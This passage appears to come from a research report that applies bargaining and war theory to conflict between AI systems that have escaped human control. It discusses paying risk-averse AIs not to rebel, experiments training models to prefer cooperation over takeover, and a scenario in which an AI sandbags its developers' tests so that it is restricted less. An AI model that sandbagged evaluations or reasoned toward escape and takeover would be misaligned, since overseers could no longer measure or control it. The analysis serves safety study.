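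Selection can even favour concern for others. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, combined simulations with mathematical analysis and found that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. When evolution acts on long-run payoffs, it favours learners that also give weight to the other player's payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz reached the opposite result because their model defines success as earning more than one's opponent rather than earning a lot. Which result applies to AI depends on how developers score their systems and on whether the scoring affects the goals an AI ends up with. Macé and colleagues say the second point is still very unclear.

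Milder spite could still matter if A and B disagreed about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.55. Without spite, A demands more than 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can agree. If A values damage to B as much as its own resources, it demands more than 0.7, which exceeds what B will concede, so they can't agree.

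## Appetite for risk and winner-take-all gambles

An agent that likes big gambles enough can refuse every division, closing the bargaining range even without spite. The bargaining model assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake, which Fearon thought reasonable for political leaders. Whether it is reasonable for an AI system depends on how much the system values each additional data centre compared with the last.

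### Three attitudes to risk

An agent is risk-neutral if each extra data centre adds the same amount of utility, which makes its utility function linear. If each one adds less than the one before, the function is concave and the agent is risk-averse. If each one adds more than the one before, the function is convex and the agent is risk-seeking, so it prefers an even chance of 100 data centres or none to a guaranteed 50.

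Suppose A again has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, so the winner gets 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. Let A's utility be the square root of its share, which is a concave function. Winning then has a utility of √0.8, or about 0.894, and war has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.894, or about 0.537. A sure share of 0.288 has the same utility, because its square root is also about 0.537, so A accepts any larger share. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

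| Utility of a share x | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.288 | 0.128 | 0.416 |
| x (linear) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| x² (convex) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.13 |

With squared utility, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to each side as all of it. The smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. War would have to destroy about 29 per cent of the prize, rather than the 20 per cent assumed here, before any division was as good for both sides as fighting.

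One cautious agent can be enough to restore a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If A has squared utility and B has square-root utility, A needs at least 0.62 of the prize and B needs at least 0.128, which leaves about a quarter to bargain over. But B's caution can weaken its bargaining position. A risk-neutral B would refuse anything below 0.32, while a cautious B would accept as little as 0.128, so a cautious AI has a reason to seem reckless.

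### Lotteries and prizes that can't be divided

Two agents with squared utility refuse to share because each would rather have a chance at everything. War gives them that chance, but so does the 60–40 lottery described earlier, which leaves the prize undamaged. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth only 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384 to A and 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256 to B. Both agents would prefer a lottery to war as long as A's chance of winning was between 0.384 and 0.744.

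Whichever side loses the lottery has a reason to attack after the draw. If B loses, it has nothing, and attacking is still worth 0.256 to it. A would have an even stronger reason. An ordinary division inside the bargaining range avoids this problem in the basic model, because each side still prefers its share to war after receiving it. A lottery needs something that binds the loser, such as a neutral system that takes control of both sides' machines before the draw.

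The classic illustration is a holy site. Suppose two communities claim the same shrine, and each thinks that owning part of it is no better than owning none. War would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying the shrine. If it survived, the stronger community would have a 60 per cent chance of holding it. War therefore gives the stronger community a 48 per cent chance of getting the shrine and the weaker one a 32 per cent chance, while drawing lots could give them 60 and 40 per cent. But the losers of the draw would have to give up a place they consider sacred, which is the commitment problem that Powell described.

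Data centres and electricity are much easier to divide than shrines, but an AI's goal can make a divisible resource effectively indivisible. For example, an AI that wants no copy of a certain program to exist anywhere gains nothing if only half the copies are deleted.

### Why many goals might make an AI cautious

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that many possible goals give diminishing returns to resources. She imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some limit. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the limit, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of everything. If reaching the limit would take the whole universe, the AI takes the gamble, because the prize is a trillion times larger.

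Suppose an AI's goal has an even higher limit, and there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that unknown physics, such as usable wormholes, would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected number is then 10¹⁸⁰, far more than the AI could make from ordinary matter, so it stakes everything on unlikely physics. Salamon suggests that this AI may still be fairly risk-averse in resources, because ten times as much matter doesn't make a discovery ten times as likely.

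That depends on what the experiments require. If one decisive experiment needed more than half of all available matter, A and B would each have little use for half, and they would again be fighting over a prize they couldn't divide. They could instead run the experiment together, since both can use the discovery, but they would then have to divide whatever it made available.

Salamon's argument is about goals one could write down, which may not resemble the goals training produces. She applies it mainly to deals between humans and an AI, and mentions several AIs only as a possible extension. But the basic point still applies to them, since two cautious agents would rather split the universe evenly than toss a coin for it.

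### Paying a cautious AI not to gamble

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to be cautious on purpose. If a system turned out misaligned, people could then pay it not to rebel. They recommend a utility function called constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α measures how cautious the AI is. Utility is 0 when the AI has nothing and approaches 1 as its wealth grows, but never reaches it. An AI with α = 0.01 gets a utility of 0.63 from its first $100 and less than 0.0001 from everything beyond its first $1,000.

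Suppose this AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it fails. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks they are only 51 per cent likely to pay. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, so x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393, and an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

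The exact level of caution matters less than one might expect. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about a $1,000 gamble, but would still accept about $3.94 million instead of a 50 per cent chance of everything. Too much caution would cause a different problem, as Thornley and MacAskill point out, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

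Their argument concerns deals between humans and AIs, so applying it to two rival AIs is an inference. Suppose A and B both have α = 0.01, and each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other would keep a treaty. A, with its 60 per cent chance of winning a war, would settle for about $110 and B for about $59, so less than $170 in total could settle a dispute over the whole world.

But if A thought B had only a 55 per cent chance of keeping the treaty, no payment would be large enough, because even an infinite sum would be worth only 0.55 to A, compared with 0.6 for war. For agents like these, peace depends almost entirely on trust rather than on how much each side gets. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that people could earn an AI's trust by reliably paying it small sums for a long time. Two AIs that had just escaped would have no such record with each other.

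### Threats and delayed takeovers

A cautious AI may be easy to threaten. Suppose A, with α = 0.01, has $1,000, and B makes a threat that gives A a 5 per cent chance of losing it all. A would pay about $700 to remove that risk, while a risk-neutral agent would pay only $50. Giving in would avoid a war for now, but it would make B stronger and teach others that threats work.

One reply is that giving in makes sense only if it makes A safer. If B can't tell whether A has complied, or might carry out the threat anyway, A gains little by giving in. An AI's developers could also counter an outsider's threat by watching the AI closely and cutting off its income if it helps the outsider. This reply is reasonable for an AI that still works for people, but A and B have no employer to protect them from each other.

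Bribes are less of a problem. If A thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that its employer will pay it $394, a stranger who offers it the universe but has a 50 per cent chance of delivering will not win it over.

Caution might also delay an attack without preventing it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that B breaks the treaty and leaves A with nothing. Over 20 years, the chance of betrayal reaches 18 per cent. If A cared about the long run and a surprise attack on B had only a 5 per cent chance of failing, A would attack.

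A defender of the proposal could reply that A cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars. If the treaty pays A $10 a day, it earns $400 in 40 days, with only about a 0.1 per cent chance of betrayal in that time. An attack would put the same money at much greater risk. The reply works if A is that short-sighted, but an AI could be cautious about gambles and still plan for the next century.

Thornley and MacAskill consider another kind of delayed takeover, in which an AI saves its wages until it is rich enough to take control. They expect a cautious AI to avoid the risky investments it would need to get that rich.

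Thornley and MacAskill point out that it is consistent to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, so nobody could exploit an AI with this preference through a series of trades. They agree that the preference looks unwise to humans, and a clever AI might also decide that it is silly. Repeating the gamble wouldn't change the AI's choice, because an agent with this utility function that rejects each of a hundred independent gambles also rejects all hundred together. Otherwise, an AI with many copies might decide that they should gamble together because their wins and losses would average out.

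### When a lead compounds

The examples so far assume that an AI with 40 per cent of resources today will still have 40 per cent tomorrow. That might be false if AIs with more data centres can build new ones faster. Suppose the ratio of A's data centres to B's squares with every new generation of chips. An equal split would stay equal, but if A starts with 60 per cent, the ratio goes from 1.5 to 2.25, then about 5, then almost 26. After three generations, A has 96 per cent of the data centres.

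B would accept 40 per cent of a fixed prize, because war gives it only 32 per cent on average. It would not accept 40 per cent if that share was going to shrink to 4 per cent. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral about what they have after three generations, and the winner of a war would have 80 per cent of what they could have had together. Then both prefer peace only if A starts with between 49.7 and 52.4 per cent. This bargaining range is less than 3 percentage points wide, compared with 20 for the fixed prize.

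Growth can also make the damage from war matter less. If the winner's data centres double every year, it recovers from a 20 per cent loss in about four months. That delay matters very little to an agent planning for the next billion years. The bargaining range shrinks towards zero as the lasting damage does.

Even an AI with a modest goal might gamble under these conditions. Suppose B wants only to protect itself from A and needs just a tenth of all data centres to do so. A 60–40 settlement gives B four times what it needs today, but leaves it with too little three generations later. War gives it a 40 per cent chance of lasting safety. B therefore prefers war, although it would accept a tenth if it could be sure of keeping it.

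An AI trained as Thornley and MacAskill propose could face the same pressure. If it believed that only total victory could protect what it cared about, a small payment would be worth almost nothing to it. But the payment could become attractive if the AI saw some chance of using it to protect itself without winning a war.

Leads don't always compound. The owner of the largest power company may already have used the best sites, and a smaller rival can copy a better chip without having to invent it. A could also settle with B by promising to share its future growth. But once A was far ahead, B couldn't enforce that promise, and A would have a strong incentive to break it.

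### What language models choose

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured how language models choose between gambles and sure amounts. In one test, a model could take a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and asked each question 50 times. This let them estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal in value to the gamble.

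OpenAI's models have become more risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, but the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly neutral. Older models could usually calculate the average too, but the details of a story were more likely to override it.

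Some models also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. In another test, the gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average value, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 per cent of the average to avoid the risk. Over the same range, the share rose from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 per cent to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would therefore accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

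Some models took more risks for themselves than for people. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a human. Llama 4 Maverick valued its own gamble at 10.44, slightly above the average payoff, which is mildly risk-seeking. An escaped AI would be acting for itself, so tests in which a model manages a person's money may understate the risks it would take.

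The most relevant question was about how many decisions out of 100 an AI could make without human review. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10, although the gamble averages 45. Its stated reasons were that human oversight catches its mistakes and that it didn't want to maximise its own independence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gambled when the sure amount was 34, and justified this by comparing the averages.

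These results show little sign of a taste for risk strong enough to rule out every division of the prize. But the tests used hypothetical questions with even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict what a model would do as an agent. The answers also don't show whether a model dislikes risk or has little use for more of the prize. Opus 5's explanation shows that a model can also turn down a gamble because it doesn't want the prize.

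### Training models to be cautious

Developers can't train an AI by giving it real chances to take over the world. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carried over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between cooperating for a modest but likely payment and rebelling for a less likely but astronomically large one. The stakes in testing were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

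Before training, the model cooperated about 2 per cent of the time. Training it to imitate worked examples of cautious choices raised the rate to about 70 per cent. Training it on pairs of answers, with the cautious one marked as better, raised the rate to 52 per cent, and adjusting its internal activity while it ran raised the rate to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. They conclude that even the best method, which left the model rebelling about three times in ten, isn't reliable enough for a safety measure.

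The models might also have learned how to answer one kind of question without becoming cautious in general. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training models on a description of a cautious character. They gave one copy of each model the description and trained another copy to respond as the first one would. The training used 960 open-ended situations and no menus of numerical gambles.

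They then tested the models on such menus. In one question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses the $70,000 if its chosen gamble fails. The second option is worth almost 50 times as much on average, but the target utility function ranks the first higher because it is less likely to leave the model with nothing.

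Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by hiding the decision in a larger task or asking the model to act instead of answer. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46–57 per cent for models trained on the original questions. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles.

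As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This might help, because the reply to the worry about delayed takeovers relies on this kind of short-sightedness. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence about how an AI would plan over several years.

Even reliable training for caution might do little to prevent wars between AIs that escape. Suppose developers train 100 AI systems to be cautious, and the training works on 90 of them. If 1 per cent of the cautious systems escape and half of the others do, about 85 per cent of the escaped systems will be ones on which the training failed. The training could prevent many wars by preventing escapes, but the AIs that still escaped would be much more willing to gamble than the average AI.

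## Hidden strength and hidden willingness to fight

A and B can go to war even if both are cautious and neither bears the other any spite, if one doesn't know how much the other will concede before it fights. Because that limit is private information, the side making a demand has to guess it, and risks war if it guesses too high.

### A demand worth the risk

Suppose A and B are risk-neutral and equally likely to win. War would cause A losses worth 0.1 of the prize, so A expects 0.4 from fighting. B's losses depend on how many backups it keeps out of A's reach, which only B knows. A makes one demand for a share of the prize, and B either accepts it or fights. A tough B has plenty of backups and would lose 0.05, so it expects 0.45 from fighting and will let A have up to 0.55. A weak B has few backups and would lose 0.3, so it expects 0.2 and will let A have up to 0.8.

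| A's demand | If B is tough | If B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A gets 0.55 | A gets 0.55 |
| 0.8 | War, worth 0.4 to A | A gets 0.8 |

Demanding 0.55 is safe because B accepts it whether weak or tough. If q is the probability that B is weak, demanding 0.8 gets A an average of 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), which is more than 0.55 when q is above 37.5 per cent. At 50 per cent the average is 0.6, so A demands 0.8 and has to fight half the time. Demanding 0.7 would make no sense, because a tough B would still refuse and a weak B would have given more.

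A knows that demanding 0.55 would certainly avoid war. It demands 0.8 instead because the gamble raises its average share by 0.05, even though it also destroys 0.075 of the prize on average. The less war would cost A, the smaller the chance of B being weak that A needs before it gambles. If war cost A only 0.02, A would demand 0.8 whenever it thought B more than 22 per cent likely to be weak.

Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tension between human states, where demanding larger concessions raises the risk of war. But Leventoglu and Tarar's *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) traces this result to models that give one side all the leverage, and shows that with a different balance the two sides can reach a deal after a delay. A could first demand 0.8, then lower its demand if B held out. This works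 only if waiting hurts a weak B more than a tough one, since otherwise both types of B would hold out.

### Why talking doesn't help

A learns nothing if B says it is tough, because a weak B would say the same. If A believed the claim, a weak B's share would rise from 0.2 to 0.45.

Proof would be more convincing, but it can destroy the advantage it reveals. Suppose a tough B has found a flaw in the software that runs A's cooling systems, and exploiting it would raise B's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, making war worth 0.75 to B. If A knew this and could do nothing about it, war would be worth only 0.1 to A, and they could agree on any share for A between 0.1 and 0.25. But if B demonstrates the flaw, A will fix it, the odds will be even again, and B will get at most 0.6. So B keeps quiet. A still believes the odds are even and demands at least 0.4, and B attacks because the remaining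 0.6 is less than it expects from war.

### When silence gives weakness away

If B can prove its costs without revealing anything else, A can also learn something from B's silence. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this argument, called unravelling, to the economists Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

Suppose three people are selling used generators worth $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. The owner of the best generator can get $3,000 by having an engineer test it in public, so she does. Buyers will then pay only $1,500 for either of the other two, so the owner of the $2,000 generator now has a reason to test his as well. Buyers can then infer that anyone who still refuses a test has the worst one.

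In the same way, a tough B will open its backups to inspection, as long as A then leaves it slightly more than war would. If B refuses inspection, A assumes it is weak and demands 0.8 from it. Both types of B settle without fighting.

Unravelling needs several conditions:

- A must know that B is able to prove its strength. Otherwise B's silence might mean only that it has no way of doing so.
- Proof must be cheap. A moderately strong B won't spend more on an inspection than it gains from one.
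- There must be a worst interpretation of silence. If B has defended either its northern or its southern site, it wants A to believe the opposite of the truth in both cases, so silence points to neither.
- B must be able to reveal its strength without revealing something that A could use against it.

Two sides may keep private information hidden even when disclosing it is free and both know it is possible. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the 2022 version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, takes an example from Kovenock, Morath and Münster. Two firms bid for a prize, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay what they bid. An arms build-up is similar, since the loser doesn't get its weapons budget back. Each firm privately values the prize at a random number between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of it.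 Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 then bid 0.32 and 0.18, so together they spend 0.5 competing for a prize worth at most 0.8 to either of them.

If the firms could agree that whoever valued the prize more would win it with a token bid, a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect to gain almost 0.64 instead of 0.32. But if they had to rely on each other's claims about their values, both would exaggerate.

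### When being able to prove things hurts

Unravelling prevents war in the example with A and B, but it can leave a weak B worse off. If nobody could prove anything and A thought B only 30 per cent likely to be weak, A would have made the safe demand of 0.55, leaving B with 0.45. Once tough agents can prove that they are tough, a weak B gets only 0.2.

The losses can outweigh the gains. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who doesn't know which. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

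| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Stay away** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. The outcome changes if the defender has an AI adviser that shares its goals and can publicly prove the defender's strength. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker can therefore infer that a defender with a silent adviser is weak, and it launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

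The defender would be better off if its adviser could commit in advance to staying silent. Without that commitment, the adviser of a strong defender always has a reason to speak.

Extra knowledge can also hurt an agent that keeps it private. In another game that Mattsson and colleagues describe, an adviser tells only the defender a useful fact. The attacker knows that the defender has been told and switches moves, which cuts the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

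*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a related danger, that someone who learns the least you would accept will offer you no more. It finds that people facing this danger can be worse off in some equilibria than if they had no evidence to disclose. If A learned B's costs and could make a final demand, it would likewise leave B with only the least B would accept.

### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

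DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for B to reveal its secrets only if A has already bound itself to a deal. They illustrate it with two countries, one of which has a hidden weak point.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong B would win a war 60 per cent of the time and a weak B 30 per cent. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. B also has a weak point at one of two sites. If A raids the right site, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.1. If A raids the wrong one, A loses 0.08, so it won't raid without knowing where the weak point is. But any inspection that measured B's strength would also reveal the weak point.

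War is worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak B, and A can't tell which it faces. Either type would accept a demand of 0.5. A weak B would also accept a demand of 0.8, but a strong B would fight, and war is worth only 0.3 to A. If the two types are equally likely, the higher demand gets A 0.55 on average, so A makes it. A strong B then fights and gets 0.5. If it had let A inspect it first, A would have demanded only 0.5, but would then have raided a weak point the inspection revealed, leaving B with 0.4. A strong B therefore prefers war to inspection.

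Now suppose B offers to disclose everything if A binds itself not to raid and to leave B with 0.05 more than war is worth to B. A gets 0.45 if B is strong and 0.75 if B is weak, an average of 0.6. That is more than the 0.55 A expected from its gamble, and both types of B gain too. The deal would fail without proof of B's strength, because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 0.55 instead of 0.25.

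The general theorem works in four steps:

1. Each side learns its own secret. It then submits a program that reads the other side's program and decides whether to disclose the secret and what to do next.
2. If both sides submit the agreed programs, both disclose, and the programs carry out the deal that fits what they have learned.
3. If one side submits a different program, the other tells it nothing and takes whatever action hurts it most.
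4. A cheat can therefore get no more than it could against a rival that was punishing it and keeping its own secrets. Any deal that gives every type of agent at least this much is an equilibrium.

For a B with secret t, the condition in the last step is:

x(t) ≥ maxₐ E[u(t, a, τ)]

Here x(t) is what the deal gives B on average, a is any action B might take, τ is A's harshest punishment, and u is B's resulting utility. B takes the average over the secrets A might have. In the example, A can go to war and hold a strong B to 0.5 or less, so a deal worth 0.55 satisfies the condition. Every efficient deal that satisfies the condition for both sides is an equilibrium.

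An earlier theorem by Forges covered agents that couldn't prove their secrets, so it allowed only deals in which nobody gained by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove that restriction by assuming an agent can withhold a secret but can't fake one. They also assume that both sides start with the same estimate of how likely each secret is, share a source of random numbers, and can trust each other's programs to do what they appear to do.

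The programs in the theorem cooperate only with exact partners, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible one. With a small probability ε, it discloses its secret and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if that program would disclose and cooperate with it. The unconditional cases stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, but they also let a cheat gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

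The program also has to hide from its rival whether a given run is a simulation, because a rival that could tell would cooperate in simulations and cheat in real runs.

### Sharing secrets between programs

If A reads B's program to check B's promises, A may also find B's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that A and B could each put a copy of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other completely, but could send out only what A's and B's programs had agreed to disclose. If either copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. A and B wouldn't need a referee to judge the dispute, but both would have to trust the box.

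*Conditional Recall* explores a similar idea, in which an agent inspects a secret and then proves it has forgotten what it saw. Each side could examine the other's weapons, negotiate over who would have won a fight, and then erase what it had seen. The agent would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner can't read. The chip can also prove to outsiders which code it is running. On one recent generation of Nvidia chips, this protection slows language models by at most 7 per cent.

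Forgetting can even benefit the agent that forgets. *Conditional Recall* describes a shop whose customer visits on two consecutive days and values the product at a random amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers a sale, it charges more the next day, so the customer is more reluctant to buy on the first day. The shop earns 0.45 on average if it remembers and 0.5 if it can prove that it forgets. Similarly, B might reveal more to A if it knew that A couldn't use the information in their next dispute.

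These chips aren't fully secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from them by tracking how long operations take and which parts of memory they use. A and B would also have far stronger reasons to break the protection than most attackers do, and one of them may have designed the chip.

Even with a secure box, A can't tell what B left out. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who announces one test, can secretly run more, and reveals only the results they like. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests are possible, and hiding bad results would help them, this person does worse than if they could promise to run only the announced test. For example, B might show A ten simulated battles that it won. If B could have run twenty, it might have lost the other ten, so the ten wins are consistent with even odds.

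B can also influence A without lying, by choosing which truths to tell it. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by the worst result it might lead to. Its opponent truthfully commits to how it would respond to one of those moves, which makes the move look safer. The cautious player switches to that move, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The cautious player may also gain.

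DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system can make and verify commitments as their theorem requires. They also doubt that neural networks trained by different developers could read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. If A and B came from rival companies, each might be willing to disclose its secrets but unable to check that the other had committed itself.

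### How well one AI could measure another

If B can't safely disclose its strength, A has to estimate it from the outside. Goldstein argues that this kind of problem makes war between AI and humanity especially likely, and many of his reasons also apply to war between two AIs.

A and B might struggle to judge each other's strength, partly because scores on standard tests are a poor guide to who would win a war. A could know that B answers 90 per cent of programming questions correctly and still not know whether B could seize a power station. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training, and neither A nor B would have trained for this war. Human rivals have often fought before, with weapons whose effects they know, but A and B would have no such record. They might also fight mainly over data and networks, where there have been few wars to learn from.

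Goldstein also points out that people can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings. This only partly applies to A, which might be much better than people at interpreting a neural network. But A would need access to B's network, and B has good reasons to refuse.

Some of his other reasons mostly don't apply when both sides are AIs. People would struggle to predict how weapons designed for human bodies would affect machines, and to work out how to fight an opponent that makes decisions in nanoseconds. But A can test an attack on its own hardware, and it may think as fast as B does.

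However, uncertainty alone doesn't cause war. If A and B are equally ignorant and both put the odds at 50 per cent, they can settle as easily as if they knew the odds for certain. Goldstein accepts this point and gives three reasons why people and AIs would actually disagree:

- They may analyse evidence in different ways. This is less of a worry if A and B learned from similar data, though their training could still have left them with different habits of reasoning.
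- People may be overconfident because they think of AI systems as docile tools. A has no obvious reason to make this mistake about B.
- Both sides have an incentive to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody has much reliable information. This applies fully to two AIs.

If each side would lose 10 per cent of the value of the disputed resources by fighting, their estimates of A's chance of winning have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to rule out every settlement. For example, if A puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent and B puts A's chance at 50 per cent, A will accept no less than 65 per cent of the resources and B will concede no more than 60 per cent.

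An AI might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a hard test therefore reveals much less about an AI's ability than passing it does, because it is easier for a strong AI to look weak than for a weak one to look strong.

Hiding strength could cause a war that neither side intended. Suppose B deliberately did badly on its developers' tests so that the developers would restrict it less. After both systems escape, A reads the results, decides that B is probably weak and demands 0.8. B is strong and would rather fight than accept. It can tell A that it was pretending, but a weak B would claim the same thing. B could retake the tests while A watched, which might be enough if they measured a skill that is safe to reveal, such as programming. But if B's strength came from a secret way of breaking into A's systems, retaking the test would show A what to repair.

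## Fast shifts in power and promises that cannot bind

Even if A and B could safely disclose all their secrets, they might still fight. Suppose each knows exactly how strong the other is, and both know that B will soon be much stronger. A may then start a preventive war, attacking while it still has the advantage because it expects to be relatively weaker later.

A would rather have a promise that B won't exploit its future strength, and B would gladly give one. But both sides know the promise will be worthless once B is dominant, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out about states.

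### Why the declining side attacks

In Powell's model of preventive war, two sides divide a flow of benefits instead of a single prize. Suppose A and B share a power station that produces one unit of electricity a year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a unit next year the same as 0.9 units today. One unit every year forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units today.

War would permanently destroy 20 per cent of the output, so the winner's prize is worth 8. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year its chance drops to 0.3. B makes all the offers, so it never gives A more than A needs to keep the peace. A compares two options:

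- If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.
- If A waits, B can give it all of this year's electricity, worth 1. From next year, B will offer only what war would then be worth to A, which is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. That is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 today, so peace is worth at most 3.16.

A attacks, although this is bad for B too. B expects only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from a war today, so it would rather give A 60 per cent of the electricity every year, which would be worth 6 to A and leave B with 4. But next year B could cut A's share to 24 per cent, and A would gain nothing by fighting over it. A can foresee this, so it doesn't believe B's promise to keep giving it 60 per cent.

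The outcome depends on how far A's chance of winning falls.

| A's chance of winning from next year | Most that peace is worth to A | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.16 | 5.6 | War |
| 0.50 | 4.60 | 5.6 | War |
| 0.65 | 5.68 | 5.6 | Peace |

The break-even point is about 0.64, but A's chance can fall to 0.3 without a war if it falls slowly enough. Suppose it drops by 5 percentage points a year for eight years. B can keep A from attacking by giving it 92 per cent of the electricity in the first year, 88 per cent in the second, and so on, until A's share settles at 24 per cent. A shift this large breaks the bargain when it happens fast, because B can't give A enough electricity beforehand to make up for it.

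War is also more likely because B makes the offers. In Powell's version, the declining side makes them, so A would keep everything that B wasn't prepared to fight for. Peace would then be worth 4.96 to A in the original example. That is still less than 5.6, but A would tolerate a fall to about 0.39 before attacking.

Powell's general condition for war compares the shift in power with the savings from peace:

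δW′ − W > T − (W + V)

Here W is what war is worth to the rising side now, W′ is what it will be worth to that side next year, V is what war is worth to the declining side now, T is the total value of the flow, and δ is the discount factor. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the right-hand side is 10 − (2.4 + 5.6) = 2. The left-hand side is larger, so no peaceful deal is credible.

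For very patient agents, if war destroys 20 per cent of the output, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning leads to war. If war destroys only 2 per cent, a shift of just over 2 points is enough. An AI that planned for centuries and expected to repair the damage quickly could therefore have a reason to fight over quite small shifts in power.

The history of states offers some support. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and notes that some scholars argue the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia's relative power from growing. But we can't tell from a list of such attacks how often shifts in power pass peacefully. The United States never started a war with the Soviet Union, even though President Eisenhower wondered, in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, whether the endless expense of deterrence might oblige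 it to start one at the best available moment.

### How AI could shift power quickly

Goldstein argues that power shifts make war between humans and AI more likely. People can expect AI systems to become vastly more powerful, so they can't trust an AI to stick to a deal it makes today. He expects AI to gain power because performance improves predictably with more data and computing, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems could speed up their own improvement. He thinks sudden gains are among the most dangerous, since rational agents may be able to avoid war by bargaining when gains are gradual.

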